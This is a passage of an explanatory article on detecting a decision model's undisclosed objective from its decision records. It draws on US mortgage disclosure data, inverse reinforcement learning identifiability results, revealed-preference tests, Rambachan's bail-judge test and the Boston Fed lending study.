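# Detecting a Deployed Model's Undisclosed Objective from Its Decision Records

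## What an outside auditor sees and what is being looked for

Automated systems approve loans, set prices and rank offers, and the firms that run them usually say what the decisions should achieve. Detecting an undisclosed objective means working out, from outside the firm, whether the decisions also serve some other end. How hard that is depends mostly on what the investigator can obtain. Often it is only a file of past cases showing who applied, what the system decided and sometimes what happened afterwards. Economists and bank regulators have worked with such files for decades, mainly to look for racial discrimination in mortgage lending, and most of the available methods come from that work.

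Suppose a mortgage lender uses a model to decide on applications. The model's stated objective, meaning what the operator says its decisions should achieve, is to lend to people who are likely to repay. A local housing group suspects that the model also serves another objective, such as favouring borrowers who will pay high fees or keeping the lender's money out of certain districts. The group cannot run the model and has only a set of decision records, each logging one case.

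An undisclosed objective is a quantity that the decisions in effect serve and that the operator has not stated, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a model trained on past profits could come to favour high-fee borrowers without any manager having chosen that. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes a similar case at Facebook. Around 2017, one of the formulas that ranked posts in users' feeds gave an emoji "reaction" five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally amplified emotional content. Facebook detected the problem only in 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021.

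The definition also depends on how much the operator has said. A lender that says it maximises profit has already disclosed an interest in fees, so the housing group would have little left to find. A promise to lend to people who are likely to repay is narrow enough to check.

### One row of the records

For US mortgages, the group can start with public data. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA) requires certain lenders to report on their mortgage business, and the public can download the data for individual applications. The table below shows an invented application, using some of the fields listed in *Public HMDA* by the FFIEC, the council of federal bank regulators that publishes the data.

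| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action taken | Application denied |
| Reason for denial | Credit history |
| Loan amount | $115,000 |
| Property value | $135,000 |
| Applicant's income | $62,000 |
| Monthly debt as a share of income | 41% |
| Race, sex and age | Black or African American, female, 35–44 |
| Location | Census tract code; minority share of the tract's population, 71% |
| Credit scoring model | Equifax Beacon 5.0 |
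| Automated underwriting system | Internal proprietary system |

Some entries are approximate. FFIEC's *Modified LAR Schema* gives the example of a $117,834 loan, which appears in the public file as $115,000, the midpoint of its $10,000 band. When the lender makes the loan, the row also has the interest rate, origination charges and other borrower costs. These help the group investigate its suspicion about fees, but a rejected applicant paid no closing costs, so the group cannot see what the lender would have earned from her.

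The gaps are more serious. The row lists the credit scoring model but not the score, and the underwriting system but not its result. Lenders report both, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removes them when it prepares the public file, along with exact dates and street addresses, to protect applicants' privacy under its policy, *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2019). A federal examiner therefore sees much more than the housing group does. Neither will find a field for repayment, the one thing the lender says it cares about. A lender's own files would show repayment, but only for the people it approved.

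Congress passed HMDA to let the public judge whether lenders were serving the housing needs of their communities. At first, lenders disclosed only totals. In 1989 Congress required them to report the race, sex and income of applicants, and to include applications as well as completed loans. The regulators released the first loan-level file in October 1991. By then the official purposes of the law included finding possible discrimination. The file for 2025 covers about 4,768 lenders, according to the CFPB's *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available*.

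### Three claims of rising strength

With a few thousand rows in hand, the housing group could make any of three claims about the lender:

1. *Group difference*: decisions differ between groups of applicants.
2. *Forbidden factor*: decisions respond to something that they should not respond to.
3. *Hidden aim*: decisions serve a particular objective that the operator has not stated.

Each needs more evidence than the one above it, and people slide from one to the next very easily.

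A group difference is a matter of counting. Suppose the lender received 400 applications from the west of the city and 400 from the east, with these results:

| District | Low-debt applicants | High-debt applicants | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 300, of whom 30 denied (10%) | 100, of whom 50 denied (50%) | 400, of whom 80 denied (20%) |
| East | 240, of whom 24 denied (10%) | 160, of whom 80 denied (50%) | 400, of whom 104 denied (26%) |

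The lender denies 26 per cent of eastern applicants and 20 per cent of western ones, but within each debt group the two districts have identical denial rates. The whole gap arises because a larger share of eastern applicants have high debt, which a lender concerned with repayment ought to consider.

Regression with controls makes the same kind of comparison for many factors at once. In its simplest form the analyst fits an equation such as

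$$P(\text{denied}) = a + b\,E + c_1X_1 + c_2X_2 + \dots + c_kX_k$$

where $E$ is 1 for an eastern applicant and 0 for a western one, and each $X$ is a control, meaning a recorded factor such as debt, income or loan size. The computer picks the values of $a$, $b$ and the $c$'s that best fit the records. The number of interest is $b$, the estimated difference in the chance of denial between eastern and western applicants who have the same values for all the controls. In the example $b$ is 0.06 with no controls and zero once debt is in the equation. Researchers on lending call a comparison of this type a benchmark test. It can adjust only for what the records contain, so a factor that the lender used and the file lacks, such as the credit score, can produce a gap that looks like a response to the district.

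Chance can also produce a gap. To check for this, the analyst tests for statistical significance by calculating how often a gap at least as large would appear if the lender's underlying denial rates were equal. With 400 applications on each side, a gap of 6 percentage points would appear about 4 per cent of the time, which is below the customary 5 per cent threshold and so counts as significant. With 100 applications on each side, the same gap would appear about 31 per cent of the time, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. Cen and Alur compare the procedure to a trial, in which the assumption of no difference is a legal presumption and whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. The threshold sets how often chance alone will lead to a false accusation, but it doesn't protect against a missing control. For example, the gap in the table is significant even though debt explains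 all of it.

A factor may be forbidden by law, as race is, or because it has no bearing on the stated objective. Claiming that a model uses a forbidden factor is a claim about cause, for example that the same applicant with the same finances would have had a different answer if she had lived in the west. Such a claim is easy to get wrong, as ProPublica journalists found when they studied the targeted emails of Barack Obama's 2012 campaign. They collected thousands of messages, surveyed the recipients and reported in one case that the campaign was targeting people by age. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014), the campaign was actually using donation history, which was correlated with age and so produced the difference between age groups.

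A hidden aim is even harder to establish. Suppose the housing group shows that living in the east lowers an applicant's chances. The lender might be avoiding minority neighbourhoods, saving on the cost of serving places far from its offices, or choosing areas where borrowers tend to pay higher fees. Any of these aims could concentrate denials in the same streets, and it is an open question whether even unlimited records would distinguish them.

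Investigators have nonetheless searched records for hidden aims. Company executives often trade their own firm's shares under preset plans, which they adopt to avoid accusations of insider trading. *The Wall Street Journal* collected millions of the forms that executives file after trading, to see whether some plans were timed for profit. The reporters could see the trades and their dates, but not the rules inside the plans. As Columbia Journalism Review points out, something innocent, such as a competitor's share price, might have triggered a trade.

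Lending researchers designed their tests to detect group differences and the use of forbidden factors. Besides the benchmark test, they use the outcome test, which compares how approved loans turned out across groups to infer whether the groups faced different standards, and the paired test, in which two applicants who differ in only one trait apply for the same loan. Largely because of the law, none of these tests was designed to identify the objective behind a pattern.

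### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment, one of the two main ideas in US law on lending discrimination, means treating an applicant differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. Sometimes the lender does this openly. The examination manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, describes a credit card with a limit of up to $750 for applicants aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 for those over 30 (FDIC, 2024). More often the evidence is comparative, and an examiner has to find similar applicants whom the lender treated differently. According to another FDIC guide, such treatment is more likely among applicants who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified. That makes sense, since an applicant with excellent finances will probably get the loan anyway.

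Disparate impact occurs when a rule that applies equally to everyone falls more heavily on a protected group. A minimum loan of $150,000 would be an example if it shut out buyers in cheaper districts where most residents belonged to a minority. The disparity alone does not make the rule unlawful. *Identifying and Addressing Redlining Risk*, a guide from ICBA, a trade body for community banks, explains that a business necessity can justify the rule unless an alternative would serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect.

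Disparate treatment is a forbidden-factor claim in which the law lists the factors. A disparate impact claim starts with a difference between groups and adds an argument about whether it is justified. Neither requires showing what the lender hoped to gain, so part of the housing group's suspicion falls outside both categories. A lender that selects borrowers for the fees they pay has an undisclosed objective, but it has not discriminated in either sense unless those fees vary with a protected characteristic.

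Disparate impact has also lost legal support. In April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact are unchanged, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), although HUD (2026), the federal housing department, has proposed removing its own disparate-impact rules. These changes affect how much weight a statistical gap carries with a regulator or in court, but the statistical methods are the same.

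Lending has the most developed methods in large part because of the long legal fight over it. Disputes soon followed the release of public records. In the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Policy Statement on Fair Mortgage Lending Practices* (1992), issued in October, a year after the first loan-level release, five federal agencies pointed to growing evidence of racial gaps in loan approval. A lender facing such evidence has a strong reason to look for a factor that the accuser's statistics left out. Decades of such arguments have probably exposed more weak points in these tests than friendly review would have.

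### Records, queries and model internals

A records-only audit uses existing decision records and can neither send the system new cases nor look inside it. An auditor with query access can submit chosen cases and see the answers. The housing group could then send the lender's model the same application twice, changing only the district. If the answer changed and the system had no randomness, the district would be the cause. With records alone, the group must instead search for past applicants who happened to be alike in everything relevant except the district. Access to the model's internals goes further, letting the auditor examine the trained parameters and perhaps the code and the formula that the lender optimised in training.

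Published access schemes classify records differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines "black-box" access as the ability to query a system and puts logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box", with training data and source code. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) puts logs under "grey-box" access. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) uses "black-box" for an auditor who sees only yes-or-no decisions, without the scores behind them. These labels do not separate how much of the output an auditor sees from who chose the inputs. The choice of inputs matters more for the housing group.

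Cen and Alur argue that query access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. One reason they give is that queries provide evidence from the system in use, whereas the same training data or code could have produced many different models. Decision records also provide such evidence if they log the system's own output. HMDA rows may not, because they give the lender's final action, and a loan officer may have overruled the model. Cen and Alur also argue that queries let an auditor test situations that have not yet arisen. Records don't allow this, because they cover only the people who applied. Cen and Alur concede, however, that queries cannot reveal what the developers intended.

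Outside auditors rarely get to choose between querying a model and reading its records. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that external researchers often work by interacting with deployed systems. This is practical for a chatbot, but outsiders reach a mortgage model through an application process, and the lender may have already replaced last year's version. According to Columbia Journalism Review, data journalists most commonly have a large dataset and little information about how an algorithm produced it. Legal rules can also favor the use of records. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the city's rules call for historical data from actual use, allowing test data only where there is too little historical data.

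Records also vary in quality. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health insurance coverage. The auditor only had to estimate differences between groups, the weakest of the three claims, and worked from summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Common privacy protections, such as removing fields and anonymising people, could raise the error rates on individual records sharply enough to make the assessments unreliable.

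## What decisions can and cannot reveal about an objective

Economists usually assume that a decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by how likely each one is. The choice then depends on the decision-maker's values, beliefs, information about the case and constraints. Decision records show the action and some of the information behind it. An auditor has to infer the objective from these records, but many combinations of values, beliefs, information and constraints lead to the same action.

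### One rejection, five explanations

Suppose that the mortgage lender earns $g = 10$ on a repaid loan and loses $L = 90$ on a default, in thousands of dollars. If an applicant's risk of default is $p$, approving her is worth

$$(1-p)g - pL$$

on average, and rejecting her is worth nothing. The lender should therefore approve when $p < g/(g+L)$, which is 0.10 here. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, and researchers have estimated similar ratios for language models in laboratory tests.

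The lender now rejects someone whose risk the housing group puts at 0.08. Her loan has an expected value of $0.92 \times 10 - 0.08 \times 90 = +2$, so a lender that cared only about repayment seems to have turned down a profit. At least five explanations fit:

- *A higher cost of default.* If a default really costs the lender 190, the cut-off is 10/200, or 0.05.
- *A mistaken belief.* The lender's model puts her risk at 0.12, at which the loan would lose 2 on average.
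- *Private information.* The group's 0.08 is an average over applicants who look alike in the file. Perhaps three quarters of them have a risk of 0.04 and the rest 0.20, and the lender can tell them apart using a field that the group lacks.
- *A limit on lending.* The lender has money for 500 loans, and 500 other applicants have a risk of 0.06 or less. Each of those loans is worth at least 4.
- *A hidden penalty.* The lender attaches a cost greater than 2 to approving her, perhaps because of where she lives.

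Only the hidden penalty is clearly an undisclosed objective. The other four are compatible with a lender that cares only about repayment, though it may be cautious, mistaken, better informed than the group, or short of money.

More records help less than one might expect. Suppose the group had so many that it could locate the lender's cut-off exactly, at 0.05. A lender that attaches a penalty $k$ to every loan approves when

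$$p < \frac{g-k}{g+L}$$

so a lender with $L = 90$ and a penalty of 5 has a cut-off of 0.05. A lender with $L = 190$ and no penalty has the same cut-off, and so does one with $L = 90$ whose model doubles everybody's risk. If the cut-off were 0.05 in the east of the city and 0.10 in the west, the same three stories would be available for the east. The lender might dislike lending there, it might lose more on each default because houses there are harder to resell, or its model might exaggerate the risk.

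### Objectives that no amount of data can separate

An objective is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would leave only one candidate. If the data would only narrow the candidates to a set, the objective is partially identifiable. Much of the theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. A reward function gives a numerical score to each action in each situation.

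Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) described the central difficulty: any given behaviour is optimal under many reward functions. One of these gives every action the same reward, which makes all behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This method selects a reward function, but the behaviour itself gives no reason to think it is the right one.

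*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a simple count of the information about rewards that is missing from behaviour. With $n$ situations and $k$ actions, a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers, but behaviour supplies at most $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities of the actions in each situation must add up to one. A lender with 1,000 kinds of applicant and two possible actions has 2,000 rewards, but its records contain only 1,000 approval rates. Even those rates are fully informative only if the lender's choices are partly random in a way the auditor understands, so that a 90 per cent approval rate indicates a stronger preference than a 60 per cent one. If a model always gives the same answer to the same application, its decisions show only which action it ranks higher.

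For one-off decisions the missing thousand numbers are harmless, since adding the same amount to the rewards for approving and rejecting an applicant changes nothing. They matter when today's decision affects tomorrow's situation. A lender might make a small loan at a loss to win the customer's later business, and an auditor who sees only the behaviour cannot separate the immediate reward from the future one. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the ambiguity remains however rich the data are. It takes the form

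$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ is the current situation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next situation and $\gamma$ the weight on the future. $\Phi$ attaches an arbitrary amount to each situation, which the agent gains on arriving and gives up on leaving. Over a long sequence these gains and losses cancel, apart from an amount fixed by the starting point, so $R$ and $R'$ lead to identical choices.

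How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which reward functions cannot be told apart using several common kinds of data. They note that ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining candidates give the same answer to the question at hand. Any of the three explanations for the 0.05 cut-off would predict next month's approvals if conditions stay the same, but they would lead to very different conclusions about whether the lender has a hidden objective.

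### Separating aims from errors

So far the auditor has had to know how the decision-maker turns its aims into actions, or has usually assumed that it does so optimally or with a simple kind of random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, any reward function can be combined with some planner to produce that behaviour. They prove this by choosing a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward.

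The lender's records therefore fit a competent lender that seeks repayment. They also fit a lender that seeks defaults but always makes the decisions least suited to getting them, and one that has no aim and follows a rulebook. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that simplicity does not single out the first explanation. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and argued that the absurd pairs are among the simplest because they require little beyond a description of the behaviour. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also gives a pair of about the same complexity with the opposite aim. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since program length depends on the programming language. They concluded that an observer needs assumptions about the agent's aims or competence that its behaviour cannot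 supply.

I would not expect an auditor to lose sleep over lenders that pursue defaults and always fail.

The milder version of the problem is more serious. The lender's model may exaggerate the risk of eastern applicants, which would be a fault in its planner, or it may penalise them, which would be part of its reward. Both explanations are believable.

A wrong assumption about the planner can also badly distort the inferred objective. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews earlier work in which inaccurate models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and mistakes about the available options were sometimes catastrophic. For example, if a lender has limited funds but an auditor assumes it could have approved everyone, the auditor will mistake the shortage of money for a preference against the applicants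 it rejected.

### What a change in conditions reveals

Some of the ambiguity disappears if the auditor can observe the same decision-maker under different conditions. Suppose that interest rates rise and a repaid loan now earns 20 instead of 10. The three explanations that agreed on a cut-off of 0.05 now separate:

| Explanation | Cut-off when g = 10 | Cut-off when g = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated objective, default costs 90 | 0.100 | 0.182 |
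| Default costs 190 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| Default costs 90, penalty of 5 on every loan | 0.050 | 0.136 |
| Default costs 90, model doubles every risk | 0.050 | 0.091 |

The penalty explanation is easier to distinguish because a fixed amount matters less when each loan earns more. The other two explanations still predict similar cut-offs, and the group would need a great many applicants near the cut-off to distinguish 0.095 from 0.091. The result also depends on the penalty being fixed. If it were always half of what the loan earns, then at any value of $g$ the cut-offs would match those of the model that doubles every risk, so changing interest rates could not distinguish the two.

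Cao and colleagues proved a general result of this type for agents whose choices are partly random in a particular way, with better actions more likely. If an observer sees such an agent act on the same reward function under two different weights on the future, or in two sufficiently different environments, the observer can recover that function up to an added constant. Skalse and colleagues likewise expect data from several environments to reduce ambiguity, whereas most sources of data from a single environment seem to share similar gaps.

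In a records-only audit, the group cannot raise interest rates to see what happens. It has to find a change that has already occurred, such as a new lending limit, and several changes tend to happen at once. Higher rates also affect who applies and how many borrowers default. Variation may not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem either, because an unknown planner may make different errors in each environment.

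### Whether any stable objective fits

Economists have an older approach, revealed preference, which first tests whether the choices fit any stable objective. Its main result is Afriat's theorem, from 1967. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, uses it to test whether a radar is optimising something, but the original setting is a shopper with a budget. If the shopper buys bundle A when bundle B costs no more, the choice reveals that A is at least as good as B to the shopper. If B is cheaper, A must be better, since the shopper could have bought B and had money left over.

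The same test applies to the choices of a lender with limited staff time. Suppose that in spring a western loan takes one hour and an eastern loan takes two, and the lender makes 10 western and 20 eastern loans, using 50 hours. It could have made 20 western and 10 eastern loans in 40 hours, so it must prefer the mix it chose. In autumn the times are reversed, and the lender makes 20 western and 10 eastern loans, again using 50 hours, although the spring mix would have taken only 40. No fixed objective that values both kinds of loan can explain both choices.

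Afriat's theorem states that the absence of such contradictions, including longer cycles, is enough for some objective to fit. For $N$ observations with prices $\alpha_k$ and purchases $\beta_k$, a utility function that increases with every good fits the data exactly when there are numbers $\phi_k$ and $\lambda_k > 0$ such that

$$\phi_s - \phi_k - \lambda_k\,\alpha_k \cdot (\beta_s - \beta_k) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } k \text{ and } s.$$

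Here $\phi_k$ is the utility of purchase $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the value of a little more money at the time. A standard linear program with $N^2$ constraints and $2N$ unknowns can check whether such numbers exist. If they do, they also give a utility function that fits the purchases. Many other functions fit equally well, including any that ranks the bundles in the same order, so Krishnamurthy recommends estimating a set of utility functions instead of a single one.

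The test is not a reliable way to find hidden objectives. A lender that always valued an eastern loan at half a western one would pass because its preference is stable, and a lender might fail only because it changed its policy over the summer. Krishnamurthy also considers how to design a system that conceals its utility function from this kind of analysis, and an operator might use such a design to hide an objective. An auditor can still ask the same kind of question as the test, which is whether any objective in a certain class could have produced the choices, rather than which objective did, and then narrow the class.

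### Rambachan's test for misranked cases

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, applied this approach to judges in New York City who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The problem has the same structure as lending. A judge releases people who seem likely to return to court, and nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have returned. This gap is known as selective labels. The test rests on four assumptions:

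1. The judge wants to avoid releasing people who will fail to appear and detaining people who would have appeared. The relative cost of these mistakes can be anything.
2. That cost may vary with characteristics on a list that the researcher draws up, such as race. All other recorded characteristics can affect only the judge's estimate of risk.
3. The judge may have any private information, but has accurate beliefs, meaning that the estimates of risk are right on average for defendants with the same recorded characteristics.
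4. The researcher can put an upper limit on the share of detained defendants who would have failed to appear.

A judge of this kind releases defendants whose estimated risk is below some threshold $t$. Everyone released has an estimated risk of at most $t$, so in every group of similar defendants the failure rate among those released should also be at most $t$. By the same reasoning, the failure rate among those detained should be at least $t$ in every group. Among defendants who are alike in the listed characteristics, it follows that

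$$\text{highest failure rate among released} \;\le\; t \;\le\; \text{lowest possible failure rate limit among detained}$$

where the highest and lowest are taken across groups, and each limit is the most that the missing outcomes allow. If the left-hand side is larger than the right, the judge has released a riskier group while detaining a safer one. No value of $t$ and no private information can explain that.

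The upper limit comes from comparing decision-makers who receive similar cases at random. For example, two loan officers might each see 1,000 applicants from the same low-risk group. The lenient officer approves 960, of whom 24 default. Even if all 40 applicants she rejected would have defaulted, the group contains at most 64 defaulters per 1,000. The strict officer approves 500, of whom 10 default, leaving at most 54 defaulters among the 500 he rejected, or 10.8 per cent. If he also approves applicants from another group who default at a rate of 14 per cent, he has misranked the two groups. A single automated model allows no such comparison unless, for example, the lender has changed its approval threshold. Rambachan also found similar results by assuming that the failure rate among detained defendants was at most a chosen multiple of the rate among those released.

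In a 2022 working paper, Rambachan tested the 25 judges who had heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, about 243,000 in total. The full sample contained more than 134,000 combinations of characteristics, with about four cases in each. That was too few to compare every combination, so Rambachan used a model trained on other judges' decisions to sort defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. When no characteristic was allowed to affect the weight given to mistakes, 24 per cent of the judges failed the test, after correction for multiple tests. This version comes closest to testing a stated objective, because New York asks judges to consider only the risk of failure to appear. With other lists of permitted characteristics, the share ranged from 20 to 32 per cent. The paper's headline figure of at least 20 per cent is therefore based on five or more of these 25 judges.

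Rambachan also proved that the test has no power in two cases. In the first, every recorded characteristic may affect how heavily the judge weighs mistakes. The judge can then have a different threshold for each kind of defendant, which can explain almost any pattern of decisions. In the second, the missing outcomes can take any value, so the judge might have known exactly which defendants would fail to appear.

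The test allows for three of the five explanations for the rejected mortgage applicant. A higher cost of default changes only the threshold, the lender may use private information, and a constant limit on lending lowers the threshold for everyone. The remaining explanations for a failed test are mistaken beliefs and some hidden penalties. A penalty of 5 on every loan would go undetected because it also lowers the threshold for everyone. But a lender could fail if it approved risky applicants who paid high fees and rejected safer ones who paid low fees, provided that fees were not among the things it was allowed to care about.

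### Dislike or mistaken belief

Rambachan interprets the failures as prediction mistakes and finds that the judges reacted too little to the difference between low-risk and high-risk defendants. That interpretation assumes the list of permitted characteristics is right. If a judge cared about something outside the list, the same failure could be evidence of a hidden preference instead.

Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, studied this problem for employers. In their model, an employer sees a worker's test score and combines it with a belief about the average productivity of the worker's group. She hires the worker if the resulting estimate meets her standard, which may differ between groups if she dislikes one of them. With the values that they use in one illustration, the lowest score at which she hires is

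$$1.25 \times \text{standard} - 0.25 \times \text{believed group average}.$$

She holds men to a standard of 6 and believes they average 5, so she requires a score of 6.25 from them. Suppose she requires 6.75 from women. She might believe women are as productive as men on average but hold them to a standard of 6.4, in which case the higher requirement comes entirely from dislike. Or she might hold them to the same standard of 6 but believe they average only 3, in which case it comes entirely from her beliefs. Every combination in between gives the same decisions.

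Data on actual productivity do not establish whether the employer dislikes women or underestimates them. Suppose women really average 4.5, but the employer believes they average 3 and has no dislike of them. A researcher who assumes her beliefs are accurate will calculate a standard of 6.3 and wrongly conclude that she dislikes women. Outcome tests have this problem because they usually assume accurate beliefs. The researcher can still conclude that the employer is mistaken, biased, or both, because an employer with accurate beliefs and the same standard for everyone would require a score of 6.375 from women, and this one requires 6.75.

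It is easy to mistake the effect of a false belief for a preference. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 economics papers on discrimination published between 1990 and 2018, and found that 62 per cent discussed whether preferences or beliefs were responsible, but fewer than 7 per cent tested whether the beliefs were accurate. In their own experiment, 577 online participants acted as employers and made wage offers to people who had taken a maths test. The employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the two groups had performed equally well. To anyone who assumed that the employers' beliefs were accurate, this would look like dislike of Americans. But when the researchers asked the employers what they expected, they wrongly predicted that Americans would do much worse. After learning the true averages, the employers changed their offers in the direction that the information implied.

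Knowing either the beliefs or the objective makes it easier to recover the other. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research on professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to serve with the aim of winning the game. The researchers could therefore estimate the players' beliefs about their chances from where they chose to serve. A lender's objective is in dispute, so the auditor needs the beliefs instead. For an automated system, the nearest equivalent to a belief is the risk it predicted for each applicant. If the records include that score, and the system rejects eastern applicants at scores where it approves western ones, mistaken predictions of default cannot fully explain the difference. The public mortgage data contain no such score. Even a lender's own score might not be a pure estimate of risk, since developers could have trained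 the model on a target that already included the hidden objective.

### Testing the stated objective instead

Decision records alone are usually not enough to recover an unknown objective. An auditor can more easily test whether the stated objective alone could have produced the decisions, because the auditor then starts with a known objective and only has to consider different beliefs, information and constraints.

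*Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) analyses a general version of this question, where an analyst knows an agent's utility function and sees a sequence of its actions, but doesn't know what information the agent had. The actions are impossible to justify exactly when some change to them would have left the agent better off whatever its information was. Misranked loans allow such a change. A lender that wants repayment and has accurate beliefs would do better to approve more people from the safer group it rejected and fewer from the riskier group it approved, whatever else it knew about them.

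The test is stricter when the operator has stated its objective more precisely. If a lender states that it earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 90 on a default, its threshold has to be a default risk of 0.10. Rejecting a single applicant with an estimated risk of 0.08 doesn't prove that the lender used a different threshold, because it may have private information about that applicant. But if the auditor can show that a group of rejected applicants would have defaulted at a rate of at most 0.08, accurate beliefs and the stated costs cannot explain the rejections unless the lender was short of money. Nor could they explain approving a group that defaulted at a rate of 0.14, even if the lender was short of money. A lender that promises only to lend to people who are likely to repay has not committed itself to a threshold, so the auditor can test only whether it ranked applicants consistently.

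Both tests need repayment data and some limits on what the missing outcomes could have been, so the housing group could not run them on the public mortgage file. If the limits are loose, almost any lender would pass. A lender could also pass while pursuing a hidden objective that happened to favour the same applicants as the stated one, or that raised the approval threshold equally for everyone. If the lender fails, the auditor still has to rule out mistaken beliefs before concluding that it has a hidden objective. If the lender has said only that it considers all relevant factors, without saying what they are relevant to, the auditor has no stated objective to test.

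## Regression studies of lending records

The housing group can use the public mortgage file for a benchmark test, even though the file has no repayment data. The file usually gives the applicant's race, whereas with most other records an auditor would have to guess it from names and addresses. When economists and journalists have found racial gaps with this kind of test, lenders have usually replied that the analysis left out an important factor.

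### Reading the result

The simplest version of the test, described earlier, adds up effects in percentage points. Many studies of loan denials instead use logistic regression, which works with odds. If an applicant's chance of denial is $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, so a 20 per cent chance means odds of 0.25. The analyst fits

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bG + c_1X_1 + \dots + c_kX_k$$

where $G$ is 1 for a minority applicant and 0 for a white one, and the $X$'s are the controls. The result of interest is $e^b$, the odds ratio. It is the number by which belonging to the group multiplies the odds of denial, for applicants with the same values of the controls. If $b$ is 0.59, the odds ratio is 1.8.

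An odds ratio of 1.8 means "1.8 times as likely" or "80 per cent more likely" only when denials are rare, though journalists and researchers often describe it in those terms. The table shows what the same odds ratio means at three denial rates.

| White denial rate | Minority denial rate | Relative gap | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.5% | 77% more likely | 1.5 |
| 10% | 16.7% | 67% more likely | 6.7 |
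| 40% | 54.5% | 36% more likely | 14.5 |

The relative gap and the gap in percentage points move in opposite directions here, so a reader who sees only one can easily be misled. The gap in points is the better guide to how many people are affected. In the first row, "77 per cent more likely" amounts to a difference of 15 applicants in every 1,000.

### The Boston Fed study

The mortgage data for 1990 showed that lenders turned down black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants. Lenders objected that the data left out credit histories and other things they considered. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston therefore asked 131 local lenders for 38 more facts about every black and Hispanic applicant and a random sample of white applicants. Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992) chose these facts after talking to lenders and underwriters, the staff who assess applications.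 Their study, *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, had 3,062 usable applications, 722 of them from black or Hispanic applicants. Lenders had denied 28.1 per cent of the minority applicants and 10.3 per cent of the white applicants.

The controls included debts relative to income, wealth, late payments, bankruptcies, the risk of unemployment, the size of the loan relative to the property's value, and the type of building. With these controls, the coefficient on race was 0.68, an odds ratio of about 2. The average probability of denial rose by less, 56 per cent. By this estimate, minority applicants with the same characteristics as white applicants would have been denied about 17 per cent of the time instead of 11 per cent.

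Munnell and colleagues also fitted an equation to the white applicants alone, which showed how much weight lenders gave each factor when race was not an issue. They then used it to predict how often minority applicants would have been denied under the same treatment. The predicted denial rate was 20.2 per cent. Differences in finances and property therefore explained 9.9 points of the original 17.8-point gap, leaving 7.9 points unexplained.

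Lenders approved 97 per cent of minority applicants with spotless records. But more than 80 per cent of borrowers had some flaw in their application, and lenders seemed more willing to overlook flaws when the applicant was white. An examiner reading one file at a time would probably miss this, because almost any denied applicant has a flaw that could justify the decision. The denied minority applicants also had worse qualifications on average than the denied white applicants. The researchers saw the pattern only when they combined applications from many lenders.

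The study had attracted a lot of criticism by the time Munnell and colleagues published a revised version in the *American Economic Review* in 1996. Critics said that it omitted variables, used the wrong form of equation, contained data errors and ignored racial differences in foreclosures. Two of the original researchers, Browne and Tootell, replied in *Mortgage lending in Boston* (1995), which has the same main title as the study. They reported that race still affected the chance of getting a mortgage after they accounted for the concerns of some of the strongest critics. According to Tootell, the economist Gary Becker and others had argued that default rates would explain the gap, which is an argument for an outcome test.

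The reply did not settle the matter. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, 2024) cites a 1998 paper by Glenn Harrison, who claimed that the racial gap disappeared when he included other variables. The original researchers had found that adding income, liquid assets, time in the job, age and marital status had little effect on the race coefficient, but a critic could always suggest another control.

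### How a missing factor creates a gap

Omitted-variable bias is the error that arises when the equation leaves out a factor that affects decisions and differs between the groups. Suppose the chance of denial really follows

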